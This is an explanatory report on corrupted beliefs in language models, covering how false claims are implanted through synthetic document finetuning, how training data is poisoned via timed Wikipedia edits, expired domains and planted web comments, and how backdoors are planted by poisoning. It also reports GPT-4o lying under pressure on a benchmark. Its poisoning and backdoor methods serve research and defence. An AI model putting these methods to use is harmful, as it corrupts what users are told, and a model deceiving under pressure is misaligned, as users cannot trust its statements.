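# Detecting False Beliefs That Language Models Hold with High Confidence

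## What is a corrupted belief, and how is its strength measured?

A corrupted belief is a false claim that a language model learned from false training text and now treats as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, produced such beliefs on purpose. They took Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta, and trained it further on about 40,000 invented documents (textbook passages, news articles, academic papers) in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. When they then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, it used 450 in the program. The request didn't include that temperature, so it came from the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

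Researchers implant beliefs like this one to study them. An attacker could also implant them, and ordinary mistakes in web text can produce them too.

### How a model picks up a fact

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability at each position. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. No step checks whether the text is true, so a recipe that wrongly says 450°F raises the probability of "450" after "bake the cake at", just as a correct recipe raises the probability of "350".

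Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of general text. Finetuning then uses far less data to adapt the model to a purpose such as answering questions. Many developers also run continual pre-training, training an existing model on new raw text to keep it current. Slocum and colleagues' method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains a finished chat model on whole documents, as in pre-training.

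An investigator can measure the probability that the model assigns to a complete answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An investigator can also measure the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, which may contain information that does not appear in the output.

### Four kinds of false output

People call almost any false statement by a model a "hallucination". In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to its present use for a claim that is false according to some reference. They want researchers to state which reference they use. That helps with scoring, but the word still covers four quite different faults, and a method that catches one can miss another.

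Often the model has no answer and guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues prove that pre-training produces such guesses even when the training text contains no errors. For example, if a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

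A slip is an error on a question that the model can otherwise answer correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected questions that a model answered correctly on all six attempts, then changed the wording around them. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had correctly named a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" when an instruction to be factual and precise came before the question. Three small models slipped on 4% to 24% of these questions, depending on the setting. Adding a line that asked for factual answers corrected between 9% and 51% of the slips, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

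Larger models also have trouble recalling facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95–98% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts when primed with the original passage. When the models answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts reliably across different questions.

A model can also state a falsehood knowingly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tests for this by giving a model a reason to misstate a fact and separately asking about the same fact in neutral terms. It counts a lie when the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answer. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the benchmark's examples. Inaccuracy is scored separately, for cases where the neutral answer is itself wrong. By these definitions the cake model is honest but inaccurate, so a lie detector that works as designed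 would not flag it.

The remedies for the other three faults do not remove a corrupted belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, and instructed it to think critically and look for contradictions. Across six implanted claims, more reasoning made hardly any difference. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice, compared the two temperatures and chose 450°F.

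The other faults all leave a better answer available. A guessing model could say "I don't know", and the scatter of its dates reveals that it is guessing. After a slip, rephrasing the question may produce the right answer. A lying model gives its real answer once the pressure to lie is removed. A model with a corrupted belief gives the false claim even under neutral, careful questioning, because training has made that claim its preferred answer.

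A model that answers wrongly may still retain traces of the truth. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that after twenty rounds of later updates, original facts that a model now answered wrongly were still detectable in its probabilities. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes finetuning that hides old facts without erasing them, so that recall collapses and later returns. So "no better answer" describes which answer is most probable, and an investigator who wants to find the true answer among the less probable ones must already know what it is. Repair can also depend on having a clean version of the model. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) reversed up to 56.8% of corrupted answers by replacing some of a poisoned model's activations with those from a clean version of the same model.

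It is hard to tell a corrupted belief from plain ignorance. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a question in about ten equivalent forms. If any form brings out the correct answer, the model is counted as knowing it. If the model gets every form wrong without expressing doubt, the paper labels the error a confabulation. This test filters out slips, but it does not separate a model that never learned the fact from one that learned a falsehood in its place, since both fail every time. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) has a related category, "stubborn" errors, in which a model keeps returning to the same wrong fact across repeated samples. Such stability is a reason to suspect a corrupted belief, but it does not show where the error came from.

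Corrupted beliefs originate in the training data. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts errors by whether the corpus contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. Of 29 non-existent software packages that Llama-3-70B recommended, 21 appeared in C4, a public web corpus used as a stand-in for Meta's undisclosed data. A match suggests where an error came from but doesn't prove that the corpus contained a false claim. Some of the names belonged to discontinued packages or to files inside someone's own project, so they were correct in their original context.

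### Preference and confidence

For a single fact, the simplest measure of strength compares the true answer with the false one. Churina and colleagues define a belief as a learned preference between two competing answers and measure it by the log-likelihood difference:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

If a model gives the true answer, "350°F", a probability of 0.60 and the false answer, "450°F", a probability of 0.02, the difference between their natural logarithms is log(0.60 / 0.02) = log 30, or about 3.4. If the two probabilities were swapped, the difference would be −3.4. The value is positive when the true answer is more probable and negative when the false one is, and its distance from zero measures the size of the gap. This measure can therefore detect a large drop in the model's preference for the true answer before its visible answers change,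 which a count of right and wrong answers would miss.

The measure depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.006 and 0.0002 also give 3.4, even though a model with those probabilities would almost always answer something else. For an answer of several tokens, the log probabilities are added, and since each is zero or negative, a longer answer tends to score lower. Churina and colleagues had few such answers, and for those, scoring the first token favored the same answer as scoring the whole answer. The largest limitation is that somebody has to supply both answers, so an investigator who does not yet suspect that the oven temperature is wrong has no pair to compare.

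Calibration concerns many answers at once. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort N answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n in its bin:

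ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 with 90% confidence and gets 51 of them right, which is 85%, a gap of 0.05. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, which is 75%, a gap of 0.15. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, where 0 would be perfect. Because the ECE is an average, one confident falsehood among ten thousand sound answers barely changes it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are fairly well calibrated after pre-training, but they measure calibration against the training text, including its errors.

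### Belief depth

A model may prefer one answer to another only because it has learned to repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge the model learned normally. They look for three properties.

Generality means that the model uses the claim in tasks that don't ask about it. The oven code tests this, as do a question about safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens and a request for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Robustness means that the model maintains the claim when challenged. The researchers test this by telling the model that it was just finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The remaining property is whether the model's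 internal activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. A truth probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, can estimate this.

A model can show some of these properties without the others, so it is worth testing all of them. Instructing a model through its prompt to accept a false claim gave good generality, but the model tended to abandon the claim when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a smaller gap of the same kind. They trained one model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked part of its prompt. On indirect questions about most types of claim, it came close to a model finetuned on that single claim, but it gave up the claim more often when a user pushed back. Its scores rose when they rewarded it for never citing the prompt as its source, but they warn that a model trained against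 a test of belief may have only learned to pass the test.

### The dispute over the word "belief"

Most researchers who use the word "belief" disclaim its stronger meaning. Sutradhar and Roger mean only that the model behaves as if it believed. This usage rests on the intentional stance, a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which holds that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict what it does.

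Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that view but explain why it is hard to apply to language models. An observer can guess an animal's motive, such as food or safety, and infer its belief from its action. With a language model, both motive and belief are uncertain because the model may be role-playing. When they told Google's Gemini, in a plausible-looking prompt, that it was the rival model Qwen, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. In the more theatrical scenarios of the MASK benchmark, telling the model it could stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. They suspect that the Qwen prompt changed the model's belief, while the theatrical ones only prompted it to role-play. They argue that SDF does not solve the problem, because researchers must still use the same contestable tests to check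 whether the finetuned model adopted the belief.

The role-play objection is at least partly testable. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures and tested it on errors of their time, such as the luminiferous aether that Darwin's contemporaries thought carried light. On a probe scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the score for these errors rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time when challenged. A more intensive form of character training raised the defence rate to 62.3%, but the probe score rose by only 0.124. Role-play can therefore leave a model's internal representation of a claim nearly unchanged, and how firmly the model defends the claim is a poor guide to how far that representation has moved. Sturgeon and colleagues concede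 that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Context dependence is harder to dismiss. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. Saying that the model believes the law, or that it does not, would fit only one of these behaviours.

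Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer the best evidence that "belief" is still a useful word for language models. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. These cases called for judgement under uncertainty, though, and a stored fact like an oven temperature may behave differently. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief shifts as a model reasons, so it is unclear whether it belongs to the model, to one conversation or to a persona.

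One practical answer is to define the assistant persona as the holder of the belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses "default belief" for what a model's ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, checked over five samples per question. The cake model's 450°F would qualify. But the study examines knowledge that a role-playing model contradicts, so it discards every question that the assistant answers incorrectly, and only those questions could reveal a corrupted belief.

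## How does false text get into training data, and how much does it take?

Pre-training text comes mostly from the public web, where almost anyone can publish, and developers can't read all of it. Some of its falsehoods are ordinary mistakes, and others are data poisoning, which is text that someone planted to change what a model learns.

### Editable reference sites

Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and many developers train on it. Developers download snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a fixed schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot and reach a model. But *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could time an edit to land in one.

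Making a snapshot of English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the copying programs work through the articles in order. Wikipedia also publishes the time of every edit, so Carlini and colleagues could check which edits the previous snapshot included and infer when the programs had reached each article. From this they could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when an article would next be copied. An attacker who adds a falsehood to an article shortly before then gets it into the snapshot, where it stays even if a volunteer reverts the edit an hour later.

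A false edit enters a Wikipedia snapshot only if someone makes it before the article is copied and nobody reverts it before then. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated from such figures that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expected that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker below these numbers.

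Carlini and colleagues also showed how an attacker could alter datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a large set of captioned pictures, for $60. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that someone had done this maliciously and found none.

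The effect of poisoning Wikipedia depends on Wikipedia's share of the training text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 4.3% for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. An attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would then control about 0.27% of the corpus. Wikipedia can be a much smaller share of newer corpora.

### Public comment sections

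*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to get false text into training data through websites other than Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, the corpus for the Olmo 3 models, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many of those pages contain text that their owners did not write, and an attacker can post comments on thousands of them with ordinary browser-automation software.

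A posted comment is still a long way from a training corpus. Graf and colleagues' analysis, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates its chances as a product of probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comment systems on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with invented question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran a program that developers use to turn web pages into plain text, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of pages, checks for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier that scores writing quality passed 47.1%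 of what was left. Together that is 5.5%, so the estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of crawled pages.

Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But the figure is an upper bound, since reaching it would require an attacker to comment on every page that has a comment system. It also counts whole pages, and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages. In a separate count of pages with comments, only 84,429 of 372,883 accepted comments from people without an account. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common platform, and not on real websites. They concede that protections against bots could leave fewer real pages open to attackers.

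An attacker can skip pages without comments, so the extraction and filtering rates matter more. Their product is about 4%, so about one in every 25 posted comments survives.

Pages with planted false comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. This is unsurprising because the filters score whole pages. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but the pass rate did not improve significantly. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

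Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text as cleaner prose before training on it. In tests, random characters planted as poison survived this rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, but false claims in plain English survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. Online advertisements did not prove to be a workable route for attackers. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because its crawler saves pages without running the scripts that load advertisements.

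### Errors that nobody planted

Scientific papers can introduce errors into training data by accident. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, yet it has appeared in published research. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, writing in *The Conversation* in 2025, traced it to papers from the 1950s in which scanning had joined words from neighbouring columns. When they gave models passages from those papers to continue, GPT-3 produced the phrase but the older GPT-2 did not. GPT-3 had no web search, so the phrase came from its weights.

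Retracted papers cause a related problem. A journal can mark its own copy as retracted, but copies elsewhere on the web may lack the notice, and their text still looks like a normal finding.

Common misconceptions get into training data because people repeat them. Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA* (2021) from 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. They chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so models err less often in general than these scores suggest. The wrong answers are still good evidence that models learn falsehoods in training, since these models could not look anything up.

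### How much false text does it take?

Researchers measure how much false text it takes to affect a model by training models on a known amount and comparing them with models trained on none. Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University added medical misinformation to The Pile, a popular open corpus, and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* paper, even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital system, puts the amount at 0.001% of the training data. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes one example, in which 2,000 false articles made up one million of 100 billion training tokens and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content about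 vaccines. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so Alber and colleagues screened answers against a graph of medical knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a false belief survives the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. They pre-trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were invented dialogues containing planted comparisons. Half of the comparisons were false facts, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest, and half were product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson. Unlike backdoors, these comparisons needed no particular trigger in the prompt to take effect. The researchers then finetuned the models on clean conversations and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers. On questions held back from training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted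 answers more often than unpoisoned models with the same later training.

In one example, when asked whether Texas is larger than California, a 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller, giving areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. The real figures are about 268,600 and 163,700.

Zhang and colleagues used a heavy dose. A tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or about a million for each of the hundred comparisons if they divided it evenly. That is as much as Alber and colleagues used for vaccines. Each comparison had only 40 short training dialogues, so each dialogue must have been repeated hundreds of times, and many developers remove such duplicates before training. Zhang and colleagues also report an effect at 0.001%, but only for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, and they did not test beliefs at that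 dose.

The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They measured the backdoor's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of a model's output. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. The pattern also held in finetuning, where a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked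 about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

But Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors. A backdoor's trigger is a rare string, so hardly any clean documents counteract the poisoned ones. Every correct recipe in the corpus counteracts a false oven temperature, and a larger corpus contains more correct recipes, so the share of false documents could matter for beliefs even if it does not for backdoors.

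Graf and colleagues pre-trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They tested three shares of this poisoned text in the training tokens, and measured how often each model gave the favoured company's completion a higher probability, compared with a clean model of the same size. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more poisoned tokens for a larger model. The table sorts some of their results by the number of poisoned tokens, calculated from the share and the model size.

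| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift toward favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
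| 65 million | 0.1% | 2,600,000 | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2,840,000 | 17.6 points |

The shift follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. At a share of 0.001%, the shift ranges from 3 to 11 points. With roughly 2.7 million poisoned tokens, it is nearly the same in the 65-million and 709-million-parameter models, although the shares differ tenfold. The fit is rough, and the shift measured is in brand preferences. The clean models picked the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time, so the rest of the corpus did little to counteract the poisoning. A falsehood that contradicts thousands of true documents may well need more poisoned tokens.

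These doses also help estimate how many comments an attacker would need to post. If one comment in 25 survives into the corpus, getting 250 in would take about 6,300 posts. Graf and colleagues treat 250 poisoned documents as enough, citing Souly and colleagues, but the documents in that earlier work averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has perhaps 50. Reaching the 520,000 tokens that moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11 points would take about 10,000 surviving comments, or about 260,000 posts. Software could post that many, but site owners would be more likely to notice.

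Later training may undo much of the effect of false text. After Graf and colleagues finetuned their models on clean instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the shift caused by the heaviest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted beliefs last in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different finetuning data, which may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pre-training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

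### Trained in or looked up?

Public chatbots repeat propaganda too, but many of them can search the web. Searching adds text from web pages to the prompt without changing the model's weights, so a false answer may disappear once the page drops out of the search results. To show that a falsehood is in the weights, a tester has to reproduce it with search switched off. Dates can also rule out the weights as the source, since a rumour that began last week cannot be in the weights of a model that finished training last spring.

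The best-known dispute is over the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Several of the chatbots linked to Pravda articles as sources, which suggests that they found the claims through live search. Some people nevertheless took the report as proof of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text to influence what models learn. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year with their own test of four chatbots. They found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They argue that these gaps, or "data voids", explain the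 false answers better than successful grooming does. Their explanation also concerns search results, and neither audit showed that a Pravda claim had entered a model's weights.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims then circulating online, including claims about wars and AI-generated images. Multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its corrections. This could be because searches still turned up the original posts, or because the models were trained before the corrections appeared and so could not have learned them.

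Some people now write false text specifically for AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes online activists who want to put enough misleading material into future training data to make chatbots useless. Their stated aim does not show that any model has learned from the material.

A more organised case came to light in August 2026. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published a hundred reports in nine days, more than half a million words in all. An advertising firm had built the site, and the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The column warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, where its sources can no longer be seen. Half a million words is roughly 670,000 tokens, more than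 the dose that moved Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11 points before finetuning. But that dose repeated a single preference, while the hundred reports may cover many claims. The reports were also all on one website, which a developer could exclude with a single rule. It is still unproven that any chatbot absorbed them, through training or through search.

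## How does a repeated falsehood replace a true belief?

A false claim about something familiar conflicts with what the model already learned. Churina and colleagues tracked this conflict during continual pre-training of four open Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on short texts about 52 facts, each with a true answer and a credible false one. For example, the capital of France was Paris or Marseille, and the atomic number of gold was 79 or 78. GPT-5 proposed the false answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. The texts imitated encyclopedia entries, news reports, academic prose, forum posts and social media captions.

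The poison ratio is the share of these texts that contained the false answer. Churina and colleagues trained models at four ratios and asked them about each fact in ten formats, including plain questions, multiple choice and sentences to complete. They counted an answer as ambiguous if it matched neither the true answer nor the false one.

| Poison ratio | Answers that gave the falsehood (all model sizes) | Average score, true minus false (3-billion-parameter model) |
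|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | above 55% | −4.5 |
| 1.0 | above 55% | −7.3 |

The score in the last column is the log-likelihood difference for the first token of the answer. At −7.3, the false token is about 1,500 times as probable as the true one.

Ambiguous answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so poisoning mostly turned true answers into false ones rather than ambiguous ones. Some of the ambiguity came from small models mishandling the format. Before any poisoning, one of them responded "The answer is 42" when asked for the name of a hockey puck.

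These runs also help show whether true text protects a model against false text, which Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments could not show. Churina and colleagues trained on four texts per step. If the texts covered the 52 facts evenly, the 3-billion-parameter model at ratio 1.0 had trained on about 90 false texts per fact by step 1,161, and its average score had fallen to −4.8. At ratio 0.1, the same model had trained on about 90 false and nearly 800 true texts per fact by the end of its run, and its average score was still above +3. The share of false text therefore seems to matter for beliefs, as well as the amount.

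### When and where the preference flips

The share of false answers tended to stay level for a long stretch of training and then jump. Counting answers exaggerates the jump, because an answer flips from true to false as soon as the model's preference score drops below zero, even if the score is falling gradually. But at ratio 1.0 the scores also fell quickly, from an average of +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610, so about two thirds of the fall came in the first tenth of training. At ratio 0.5 the average fell more slowly, to about −0.6 halfway through and −1.5 at the end. A developer who tests a model only occasionally during an update could find that it gets a fact right at one check and wrong at the next.

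Churina and colleagues estimate that the first visible shift under full poisoning took about 100,000 tokens. Given their batch size, it could have taken up to a million, but that is still only about 20,000 tokens per fact.

They also looked for where in the model the preference changes. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which revises the activations from the layer below. A technique called the logit lens feeds the activations from a given layer straight into the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. Doing this after each layer gives a score for the true answer against the false one at every layer.

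After poisoning, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on the question about the fastest animal still favoured "cheetah" up to layer 24 of 36. The score began to fall sharply at layer 26, crossed zero around layer 28 and ended at −11.5, strongly in favour of "tiger".

At ratios of 0.5 and above, the reversal came on average in roughly the last third of the layers. But the other questions don't support the general claim that the poisoned model still has the truth and loses it just before the output. The question about the zebra, which the poisoned texts called an okapi, flipped as early as layer 9, and across all 52 questions the middle layers averaged close to zero with a wide spread. The logit lens is also imprecise for earlier layers, whose activations are not yet in the form that the output step normally receives.

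Churina and colleagues used activation patching to test whether those layers produce the false answer. They ran a clean model and a poisoned one on the same question, copied the clean model's activations at one layer into the poisoned model, and let the computation continue from there. They copied the activations at the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer. This restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the final layers.

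Some of that success is expected from the method, because the last layers' activations at that position almost determine the next token, so replacing them comes close to replacing the answer. The researchers got better evidence by switching off attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, one at a time. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the few heads with large effects were concentrated in the later layers. In the smallest model, influential heads appeared as early as layer 1, so the location of these heads may depend on model size.

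Churina and colleagues also conclude that stronger false preferences are harder to repair, but the correlations they report seem to show the opposite. In the larger model, the correlation between a question's score before patching and its improvement afterwards was −0.74, so more corrupted answers tended to improve more. Even a large improvement, however, can be too small to make the model prefer the true answer again.

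Falsehoods taught in English carried over only partly into Russian. The training made correct answers to the same questions rarer in both languages, but the English answers increasingly gave the planted falsehood, while more of the Russian answers matched neither the falsehood nor the truth.

### What 52 facts can show

The training text in these experiments contained only the 52 facts, in true or false versions, whereas a real update would mix a falsehood with millions of unrelated documents. The largest model tested also had only 7 billion parameters. The results therefore show the effect of concentrated repetition, but not how much repetition it would take to change a belief in a commercial model.

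Such narrow training also harms the model in other ways. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the poisoned 3-billion-parameter models scored about 0.37 to 0.41, down from 0.53 before training. The narrowness of the text is a likelier cause than its falsity, which Churina and colleagues blame. Their matched control, a model trained identically except that true statements replaced the false ones, lost at least as much, about 0.15 to 0.17. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, barely moved in most runs, so a developer relying on that test would have had little warning of the damage.

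The poisoned models could also give reasons for their wrong answers. One model, given its own wrong answer and asked to explain it, wrote that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. The prompt had supplied the answer, which weakens this as evidence of belief. With longer training, the explanations became incoherent, but the models kept giving the false answers. Asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, one model wrote a forum post about planning a long weekend there.

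### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) places a claim in much richer text. Slocum and colleagues carry it out in four steps:

1. They prepare a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It supplies background, supporting evidence and consequences. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the description would have to settle whether a year on Earth has a different length.
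2. A language model lists types of document, then thinks up specific documents of each type, writes them in full, and finally criticises and revises them. The result is about 40,000 documents averaging 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
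4. They finetune a chat model to predict every token of the mixture except the tag, so it learns to produce such documents after the tag without learning to produce the tag.

One universe context credited an invented researcher, Dr Elena Marconi, with the supposed discovery that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by the Fibonacci sequence. The finetuned model learned supporting details along with the claim. When Slocum and colleagues later asked it to improve a trading program, it built the effect into its code and cited Marconi's 2018 research.

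Writing 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. An attacker could therefore afford to produce the text but would still have to get it into a training corpus.

SDF gives researchers a known falsehood on which to test detection methods, but its training mixture is unlike natural text because half of it concerns a single claim. SDF can also have side effects that a naturally acquired error might lack. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. They calculated a score by subtracting the average probability of "real" for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real ones, so a score of 1 meant perfect separation. SDF on a single false fact lowered this score when the fictional things were newly invented, such as the "Ondari River". A detector might respond to this general credulity and miss the false belief.

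### Plausible claims go in more easily

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims and sorted them into four classes by how much each claim conflicts with the model's existing knowledge.

| Class | Example | What the claim has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, as the model's training data ends before the event |
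| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

Only the last three classes replace a true belief the model already had. Before any finetuning, the model often treated the invented later events as plausible, partly because the real events were surprising. Slocum and colleagues mention another subtle claim in a summary of their work, that children dream in black and white.

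SDF worked well on most claims in the first three classes and less reliably on egregious ones, which models used less in practical tasks and abandoned more readily when challenged. The researchers could partly predict success by giving the original model multiple-choice questions and recording how much probability it assigned to the false option. Across the 24 claims, that probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in most measures of success. The model's 1-to-10 ratings of each claim's plausibility were much weaker predictors.

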